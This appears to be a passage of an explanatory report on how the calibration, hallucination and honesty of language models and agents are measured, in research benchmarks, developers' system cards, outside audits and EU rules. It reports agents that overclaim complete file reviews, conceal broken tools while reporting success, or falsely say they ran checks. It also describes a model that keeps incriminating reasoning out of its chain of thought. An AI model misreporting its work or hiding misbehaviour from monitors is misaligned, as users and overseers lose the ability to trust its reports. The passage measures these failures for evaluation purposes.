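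GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its average profit stayed around zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half of them, and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so an evaluator who looked only at those stated chances would have missed most of the change. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates and some caution about losses, but were poor because the estimates were too high.

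The researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning in both experiments because a model could otherwise solve the task before making its prediction. Models that reason first may predict better, but their results would then partly reflect an attempt at the task.

### Forecasts during a task

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show why multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability of completing a task, even when every step is perfectly calibrated.

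An agent's confidence in each step of a task isn't enough to work out its chance of completing the whole task, even if that confidence is calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and each succeeds half the time. An agent that gives each step 50% confidence is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if both steps depend on the same coin flip and succeed only on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds.

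Multiplying confidence across steps also magnifies overconfidence. An agent that claims 90% confidence per step but succeeds 80% of the time is off by 10 points on one step. Over four independent steps, it would claim 66% confidence but succeed 41% of the time, a gap of 25 points. Lin and colleagues found this effect in chains of four questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.20 on single questions and 0.36–0.53 on whole chains.

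They therefore propose asking about the whole task directly:

1. After each step, the agent states the probability that it will complete the task.
2. When the run ends, the evaluator compares all of these forecasts with the final result and computes their ECE.
3. The evaluator also reports the signed gap between average confidence and success rate at each step, so that early and late errors can't cancel out.
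4. A simple baseline predicts success from the step number alone, to show whether the agent's forecasts add anything.
5. A Brier score and AUROC accompany the ECE.

Lin and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, where agents had up to six steps to answer questions that draw on several articles, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where they had up to 50 steps. A positive gap in the table means overconfidence.

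| Task and model | Success rate | Early gap, in points | Late gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, but the change is in the same direction in all four cases. The agents didn't necessarily grow more confident. The published gaps imply that Qwen2.5-32B's average forecast on HotpotQA was about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth, while the success rate fell from 66% among all runs to 13% among the 15 that reached the sixth step. Runs on easy questions ended early, and the agent hardly lowered its forecast when a question took more steps.

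On ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted success better than either agent did. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while the agents' own forecasts reached 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's figure is below chance, so it tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked outcomes better than the step number did, so an evaluator can't assume a result on one task will hold on another.

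Barkan and colleagues found a similar problem on 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They asked ten models for a new forecast after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

ALFWorld includes a planner that can measure how far the agent is from its goal, so it also shows how early errors affect the rest of a run. In runs with an error, the first step away from the goal came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models had about 85% confidence in that step. The agent later recovered the lost progress in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but only about one in ten of all runs with an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used up in recovering.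 Even an accurate warning near the end would have come too late to help.

### Reports after a task

Once an agent stops, the user usually relies on its final message to learn what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether these messages are true. Each of the five tasks in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, requires an agent to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review and does not encourage lying.

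The evaluators used logs of the agent's actions to check whether text from every file had reached the model. A file counted if at least one line unique to it had. A judge model then compared the agent's report with this record. An agent that had skipped files could admit it, not mention it, or claim a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. The agent skipped at least one file in 67.9% of them, and its report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. The table shows four of the models, with 100 runs each.

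| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Claimed a complete review | Misleading, of all runs | Misleading, of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 56% | 95% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 62% | 76% |

As with hallucination rates, the comparison depends on the denominator. Fable and Grok look almost equally likely to give a misleading report when they leave work unfinished, but Grok left far more unfinished, so its users would receive misleading reports more often. Grok also rarely made an explicit false claim, so an evaluator who counted only those would rank it best of the four.

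Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users had a reason to check further. When the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the agents generally covered more files, but they were no more honest about the reviews they still left incomplete.

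These rates don't apply to agent work in general. The team made the file collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. It also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. The comparison also tests something different from factual knowledge. An agent's transcript shows which files it opened, so the agent only has to describe that record accurately to give an honest report.

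Other researchers make tasks impossible, for example by breaking a tool or removing a file. Smyth and colleagues cite one such study in which agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines 339 unfaithful claims and finds that 69.3% overstated how far a task had succeeded. The rest misreported observations, cited the wrong evidence or gave faulty technical explanations. Because all 339 claims were unfaithful, the 69.3% does not measure how often agents mislead. Some developers run their own tests for false reports of success and publish the results in system cards.

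### What agent leaderboards include

The headline scores of the agent benchmarks described earlier depend only on the work an agent completes, so they include none of these measures. Research benchmarks include some of them, but their methods are incompatible. Lin and colleagues reviewed a core set of 120 papers and found no shared collection of agent runs from several fields that evaluators could use to compare forecasts under one protocol.

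Leaderboards could add forecasts with little extra work. The agent would write one extra line per step, and the evaluator would compare it with the final result, which the leaderboard already records. To check final reports, an evaluator would also need complete logs and a rule for what counts as doing the work. OverclaimBench requires only one line per file, which is easy to apply but lenient. Among runs in which the agent opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

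## What do developers' system cards report?

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, because they have their models' token probabilities and hidden states, copies from before and after each stage of training, and records of real conversations. They publish some of the results in system cards, but they choose the tests and sell the models being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both report how their models deal with the limits of their knowledge, but in quite different ways. The comparison below covers only these two companies, not Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

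### From a calibration plot to counts of answers

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a calibration plot, which compared the probabilities the model gave to answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, but less closely afterwards. An outsider could not have made this comparison, because it requires the version of the model from before post-training, which customers never used.

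By its GPT-5 card in 2025, OpenAI was counting abstentions on SimpleQA. Its GPT-5.2 card reported a different test. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the replies. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error.

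Anthropic's recent system cards report how many factual questions a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. They also include tests in which the question is flawed or incomplete. The table lists some of the tests from each of seven cards. A test missing from a row may still appear in that card, or may exist but be unpublished.

| System card | Test material | What the developer counts |
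|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Wrong claims, and replies with a major error |
| GPT-5.5 | Conversations that users flagged for errors | Factual errors |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagged conversations, coding tasks, and tasks with a broken search tool | Factual errors, misreported work, and failures to admit that the tool was unavailable |
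| Claude Mythos Preview | Three sets of factual questions, false premises, and missing inputs | Right, wrong and unsure answers, net score, and honest replies |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four factual tests, false premises, missing tools or context, and MASK | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and honest replies |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Factual questions, and instructions to state falsehoods | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, net score, and compliance with the instructions |

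Unlike the GPT-4 plot, the measures in the table don't compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. A net score penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model was 55% or 99% confident.

Several of the cards, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also report refusals of harmless requests, but those refusals concern safety policy rather than gaps in knowledge.

### Claude Mythos Preview on 100 hard questions

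*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three benchmarks that the model took without web search or other tools. The key metric was net score. On one of the three, 100Q-Hard, the model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, so it must have answered the remaining 27.0% incorrectly.

These shares give a net score of 33.1 points per 100 questions. Readers can also use them to apply their own penalty for errors. With a penalty of 3 points, which suits someone who needs to be at least 75% sure, Mythos Preview would score 60.1 − 81.0 = −20.9, which is worse than the zero a model would get by never answering. The break-even penalty is about 2.2. The model expressed uncertainty on about a third of the questions it didn't answer correctly and gave wrong answers to the rest.

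If 100Q-Hard has 100 questions, as its name suggests, the score is also quite uncertain. A result of 60.1% isn't a whole number of questions out of 100, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance differences between replies, but not the uncertainty from using only 100 questions. For a model that is right about 60% of the time, the choice of questions alone would typically move the score by about 5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but a gap of 2 or 3 points would still be weak evidence that one knows its limits better.

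In its later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower. If its answers to the other questions stayed about the same, slightly fewer than half of its additional answers were right. Accuracy alone would make the less cautious model look better, as with o4-mini on SimpleQA, so all three shares matter.

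Artificial Analysis measured a similar change in Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model answered more often when it was uncertain, and that its hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark rose by 14 points over Opus 4.8, to 50% of the questions it didn't get right. Its overall score still improved by 7 points.

### GPT-6 Astra on errors that users reported

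The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one test, and its material comes from real use. Users of earlier models had flagged ChatGPT conversations as containing factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details, ran its newer models on these conversations and recorded two things:

1. whether the new reply contains any factual error
2. whether it repeats the particular error that the user flagged

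Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was largest at settings that make the model answer quickly with little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test deliberately collects conversations that are prone to errors.

This approach has an advantage over a set like 100Q-Hard because people asked the questions for their own purposes. But users can only flag errors they notice. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine and gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out, so the test probably contains too few of the errors that are hardest to detect.

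The selection can also make a new model look better than it is, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam made models look overconfident. Suppose two models each make errors in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, including 50 where both do. Users flag the older model's 100. When the developer reruns those conversations, the older model might make errors in only 80, because some of its original mistakes were due to chance, while the newer model makes errors in 50. The newer model would appear to have cut errors by more than a third, although the two are equally reliable overall.

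The effect on the comparison between Astra and Sol depends on which models produced the flagged conversations. If most came from models older than Sol, both would benefit from the selection. The measure of repeated errors has the same weakness, because a model that makes different mistakes would repeat fewer of the old ones even if it made just as many overall. The first measure partly avoids this problem because it counts any error.

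Neither measure counts abstentions. Astra could have reduced its errors by knowing more, by declining more often or by leaving out doubtful details, and readers can't tell which from the two error rates. Outsiders probably can't rerun the test to find out, because it consists of users' conversations. The SimpleQA test in the GPT-5 card, however, counts abstentions and is public, and when Kalai and colleagues repeated it, they got a noticeably different abstention rate.

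OpenAI's card includes HealthBench, a public test whose rubrics have a theme on responding under uncertainty. The card reports one overall score for each of four versions of the test. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. On the original version, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters by which its average reply exceeds 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if its average is below 2,000.

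| Model | Before adjustment | Average length, in characters | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

Astra ranks first after the length adjustment, but Terra and GPT-5.5 score higher than Astra without it. Discouraging padding is reasonable, but the adjustment penalizes useful warnings equally. Adding 100 characters about weak evidence to every reply would lower the score by about 0.6 points, so the warnings would have to raise the rubric score by at least that much. The card's HealthBench scores combine all the themes, so they don't separately measure how a model handles uncertain medical evidence.

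### False premises, missing tools and misreported work

Anthropic and OpenAI both test whether a model pretends to have information or tools that it lacks. CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) describes Anthropic's category of "input hallucination", which includes inventing the contents of a file or pretending to have access to a tool. Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% when a tool was unavailable and 91.8% when context was missing. The article calls these hallucination rates, but they must be shares of honest replies, because it also describes the results as gains. The model pushed back on 77.2% of questions with a false premise.

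In OpenAI's version of the missing-tool test, a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The evaluator checks whether the model's final message acknowledges this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to acknowledge the broken tool ten times as often as Astra. Anthropic's test is similar, but readers can't use the two results to rank Astra against Opus 4.7, because the companies wrote different tasks and may use different criteria for honesty.

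A second OpenAI test covers what models claim about their own work. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, the evaluators count misleading statements in the final response, such as a false claim that the model ran a check or is still working in the background. Sol made such statements at four times Astra's rate. This result compares two models from the same developer, while the OverclaimBench rates in the previous section allow comparisons between companies.

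OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that it adds in its own products to prevent this kind of deception, so ChatGPT users should encounter the problem less often than in these tests. Companies that use the model through OpenAI's API may need to write such instructions themselves.

The card also describes tests of whether models respect restrictions. OpenAI built two of them after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have trained on them, which makes good results more convincing. In describing the two honesty tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether it built them after training too.

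A broader comparison in the card covers more than 54,000 tasks that simulate Astra's use for coding inside OpenAI. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The evaluators identified misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better at controlling what it writes there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved in other tests too.

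Anthropic uses an automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists some of the failures the audit tracks, including important omissions, not disclosing bad behaviour, and evasiveness on controversial topics. Tracking evasiveness reflects a principle that a model shouldn't give vague or heavily hedged answers just to avoid controversy. MASK doesn't penalise evasion, so a model that learned to evade difficult questions could improve its MASK score while doing worse in the audit, which is an argument for publishing both results.

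Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best overall audit result of any model so far and an extension of Anthropic's alignment tests to longer and impossible tasks. Impossible tasks are useful here because the evaluator already knows that a claim of success is false.

A model can do well on alignment overall and still become less honest. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to state claims it knew were false. As with MASK, the person giving the instruction may know the claim is false.

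Making a model more honest can also make it worse in other ways. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that honesty improved considerably, especially in agent tasks, but that resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document) got somewhat worse. He thinks the likely reason is that Anthropic removed some of its training against such attacks because that training encouraged dishonesty. A card that reported only one of the two results would misrepresent the change.

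### Comparing one card with the next

Successive system cards need to use the same test to show whether a developer's models are improving. OpenAI has kept part of its approach: the GPT-5.5 card used conversations flagged by users, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*, and the Astra card does so again. The GPT-5.5 card reported more overconfident answers than before but fewer fabricated tool results, and OpenAI suspected that some of the apparent errors were false positives. Earlier models are harder to compare because the GPT-5 abstention figures and the GPT-5.2 error rates measure different things.

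Scores on the same kind of test may not be comparable across system cards. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the scores with those from earlier cards. The card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. OpenAI also retires tests once recent models do almost perfectly on them. It is safest to compare models within the same card.

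Even then, the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. Aigazine reports results for three models from the GPT-5.2 card:

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. The newest model made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 and gave 34% fewer replies with a major error. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27% and 21%. Aigazine's headline figure of 40% falls between the two reductions for GPT-5.1, the more favourable baseline.

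Anthropic has also changed its factual tests, though the kind of test has changed less. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes three benchmarks for Mythos Preview, and CCStartup reports four for Opus 4.7, both in April 2026. Both cards give the three shares, so a reader can calculate a net score and a hallucination rate on either base, provided the cards have at least one test in common. The opening of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 card describes hallucination as "markedly improved". A reader couldn't calculate these figures from that summary alone, but the detailed results later in the card make the claim useful to someone choosing a model.

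Developers also correct cards after publishing them. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after release, because it had set up the test wrongly. It also updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

Anthropic's correction to its Claude Opus 4.6 card shows that a score can depend on how the developer handles unintended solutions. The model had solved some problems in BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, in ways Anthropic did not intend. For the test with one agent, Anthropic marked three such solutions wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the test with several agents, it removed the leaks and reran 11 problems. Eight of the answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it further. The effect was tiny here, but the same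 choice could matter on a test with 100 questions.

A published list of changes lets readers see such decisions. Because cards can change, anyone who quotes one needs to give the date of the version they used.

### What reaches launch announcements

The Astra card opens with seven points that OpenAI considers the most important for safety, which also appear in OpenAI's *Safety overview*. They cover cyber capabilities, jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and safer handling of risky requests. None mentions factual errors or calibration, though the card later reports a large improvement in factual errors. OpenAI may regard hallucination as a quality issue rather than a safety issue, but people who read only the summary won't learn about this improvement.

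OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These scores measure how much the model can solve. It fails so few of these problems that readers need other evidence to judge whether it recognises its limits and how it behaves when it can't solve a problem.

Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5 begins with performance, including a tester's account of moving 680,000 lines of code in under a day. It also puts the behavioural audit near the top, but users can't tell from an overall audit result how often the model will invent an answer to a factual question.

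Press coverage can simplify the results further. CCStartup's article distinguishes four kinds of honesty test for Opus 4.7 and notes that it couldn't verify Anthropic's results independently, but its headline gives only "a 92% honesty rate". Someone who read only the headline could easily think that 92% of the model's answers are true. The 77.2% figure for false premises would be more useful to a user who is unsure whether their question makes sense.

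Karo Zieminski criticises OpenAI for not leading with GPT-5.5's result on AA-Omniscience, where the model gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. The rates were 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This figure may be more informative than another mathematics score for a user deciding whether to check the model's citations.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of an earlier Anthropic card, Mowshowitz complains that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro names tests without giving their results, and that Anthropic does the same in several places. Readers then have nothing to compare. He also objects that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what one of the tests in the GPT-5.5 card measures. The model scored 96.3% on that test, down from its predecessor's 99.8%, but without a clear description readers can't tell what has become worse. His reviews are one commentator's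 opinion, and he judges the documents without testing the models.

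## What do outside auditors, standards and laws ask for?

Outside evaluators can ask questions that developers leave out of their system cards. In July 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day, and it continued for ten weeks. The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, lists five criteria for judging the answers:

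- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate, free of hallucination and true to the evidence.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limitations and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
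- **Civic responsibility:** whether it is balanced on democratically important questions, avoids amplifying misinformation and helps people take part.

Communicating uncertainty is one of four parts of the transparency criterion. A chatbot that cites good sources but never expresses doubt could still do reasonably well, depending on how the markers weigh the parts. Timeliness also covers part of self-knowledge, since a chatbot has to notice that a fact may have changed.

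### What Full Fact found

For the first report, staff marked chatbots' answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But they presented old information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

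TRT Haber's Turkish news report on the results, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes some of their errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek replied that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes said that a weekly payment to asylum seekers was £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

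Gemini made a different kind of error when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The result, 12,210, wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. If Gemini had noted that this was its own calculation and not an official statistic, the reader would have had a reason to check it.

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, considers the chatbots' tone the main problem. They sound equally confident whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. This is a failure of faithful expression, and Full Fact's daily answers could help measure it. For example, when asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. (England's women won the European Championship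 in both years.) Suppose a chatbot says 2025 on 70% of days and 2022 on 30%, and never hedges. Under the formula from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, the gap between wording and confidence is 0.3 on the days it says 2025 and 0.7 on the days it says 2022. The average gap is 0.42, so the chatbot's faithfulness is 0.58.

A score like this would need careful interpretation because a chatbot with web access may find different pages on different days, its developer may update it, and the correct answer may change. Asking the question 20 times within an hour would remove most of this variation, but would not show whether the chatbot updates its answer when a fact changes.

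Asking the same questions repeatedly also can't make up for having so few. If each chatbot answered all 22 questions on 70 days, it would have given 1,540 answers, but each question would still account for about 4.5% of the total. Replacing one question could therefore change a chatbot's overall accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The questions mainly concern British public life, so the results are little evidence of how accurate the chatbots are on other countries' law or on programming. And because the chatbots give no probabilities, the answers don't show whether their confidence is calibrated.

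Hand marking has compensating advantages. A fact checker can notice that an answer about voting rules leaves out Northern Ireland, while an automatic grader might pass it if the answer key doesn't mention the omission. Full Fact also promises on the project's web page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, to publish the results in full so that other people can check the marking.

The charity had earlier tried a less systematic test. From February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims the charity was about to fact-check, then asked again after publishing the fact check. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, but the count doesn't measure how often such errors occur. The errors included several models' claims that an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window was real. For breaking news like this, the best answer is often that nobody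 has confirmed the claim yet.

### Larger tests of public information

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, measures abstention directly. It generated over 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the government's website, gov.uk, for its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark. It used them to compare 11 models on factuality, frequency of abstention and answer length.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that models gave many correct answers but rarely said when they didn't know. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, wrongly told users that they needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Long answers also made the facts people needed harder to find.

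One of the models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was among the more cautious on AA-Omniscience, which had harder questions and a prompt that encouraged abstention. The ODI's finding describes the models as a group, so Haiku may have been an exception. Even so, the contrast is a reason to test abstention with the kinds of questions and prompts that ordinary users write.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company also found that the answers that looked most professional and best cited were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, readers who judge answers by their polish will trust the wrong ones. Forum AI's test covers over a hundred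 times as many questions as Full Fact's, but it relies on the judgment of the company's own AI model, which graded the answers. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

### What the specialist evaluators test

The best-known independent evaluators of advanced models mostly study other risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, concentrates on areas such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. Its work sometimes touches on accuracy. In a large study of political persuasion, AISI researchers and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study did not test whether the models' confidence in those claims was justified.

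AISI already has much of the software it would need to test this. Its evaluation program, Inspect, is free, and an accompanying public library includes SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator could use them to count abstentions and compare stated confidence with accuracy.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek's models and compared their capability and cost with those of American models. It also tested how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak them, and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Some of the capability tests had factual questions, but CAISI didn't set out to compare calibration.

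METR, a non-profit research group, is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. In this measure, a failed task counts the same whether the agent admits it couldn't finish or falsely reports success. METR also investigates cheating and deception by agents, which bears more directly on whether their reports are honest.

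MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, which tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard and grades them on a five-point scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". One category, defamation, concerns false and damaging statements about living people, and another covers specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. None of the categories covers harmless factual errors, so a chatbot could get a good grade in both and still invent the date of a treaty.

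None of these flagship tests scores a model on calibration or on whether it abstains when it doesn't know the answer. One reason is that both governments narrowed their institutes' remit in 2025, when they replaced "safety" in the institutes' names with "security" in Britain and "standards and innovation" in the United States. Another is that a successful attack on a power grid would do more harm than a wrong date for a football match. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce ordinary factual errors, because customers notice some of them.

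There is also a technical reason. Abstentions hide what a model can do, so an "I don't know" that would be a good answer on SimpleQA could make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators therefore try to get models to answer anyway, and may have little reason to reward abstentions.

### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define that level. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy level and the metrics they used to measure it. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

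Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, to give information that helps the user interpret the system's output. A provider could reasonably explain there that a confidence score of 80% means the system is right about 80% of the time. But neither article mentions calibration, hallucination or abstention, so a provider could probably also comply by giving an overall accuracy figure and describing where the system does worse.

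These duties are legally binding, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They also don't cover every chatbot. A general chatbot that misstates the benefit rules normally doesn't count as high-risk, although a system that an authority uses to decide who gets benefits can.

European standards bodies could later supply a more exact measure. Under Article 40, regulators presume that a system built to an official harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A standard on accuracy could therefore include a calibration test without a change to the Act. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but prescribes no calibration measure for the models.

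### Hallucination in the EU Code of Practice

Different articles apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 53 requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread on a large scale. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to help developers comply, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models.

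Hallucination does appear in that chapter, which is available on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten model tendencies that could be sources of systemic risk. The fourth is to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources of information, and the sixth is unreliable performance. Developers who sign the Code agree to consider these tendencies when they look for risks.

A developer may consider hallucination without measuring it. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, developers must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hallucination isn't one of them. The Code would require more only if a developer identified a separate systemic risk to which hallucination contributes, such as false medical advice that endangers public health across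 Europe. Appendix 1.2.1 also requires the risk to be specific to highly capable models, to have a significant impact on the European market and to be able to spread at scale, and an error such as an invented birthday would meet none of these conditions.

The Code is more exact about how to run an evaluation than about what to measure. Evaluations must be reproducible, valid within the test and informative about behaviour outside it. Most need at least 20 business days. The glossary requires evaluations to be "suitably calibrated", meaning that test results should predict behaviour in real use, so an evaluation could meet this condition even if the model it tested was overconfident.

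The rules on drawing out a model's full abilities follow the same logic as the specialist evaluators' work. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires enough engineering time to find refusals that might make a model seem less capable than it is. The Code also lists a model's ability to reason about itself as a possible source of risk, since such a model might recognise that someone is testing it. A model also needs some information about itself to judge its own limits, but the Code doesn't treat that judgement as a separate ability worth measuring.

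The access rules could still help an evaluator measure calibration. Where appropriate, evaluation teams should get access to a model's activations (its hidden states) and logits, the raw values behind its token probabilities. Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent outside evaluators, whom developers must normally involve. Those evaluators could use methods that companies' closed APIs usually rule out, but the Code gives them this access to assess systemic risks, not to test models on everyday factual questions.

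The Code can also apply to a hallucination after it has caused serious harm. If a model's answer directly or indirectly leads to someone's death, the developer must send an initial report within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to health, the limit is 15 days. These reports could reveal dangerous failures, but they wouldn't show how often models hallucinate, because they would leave out harmless errors and correct answers.

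A developer can ignore the Code and show by other means that it meets the binding duties. Neither route requires it to keep its hallucination rate below a set figure. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Confabulation and "knowledge limits" in NIST's guidance

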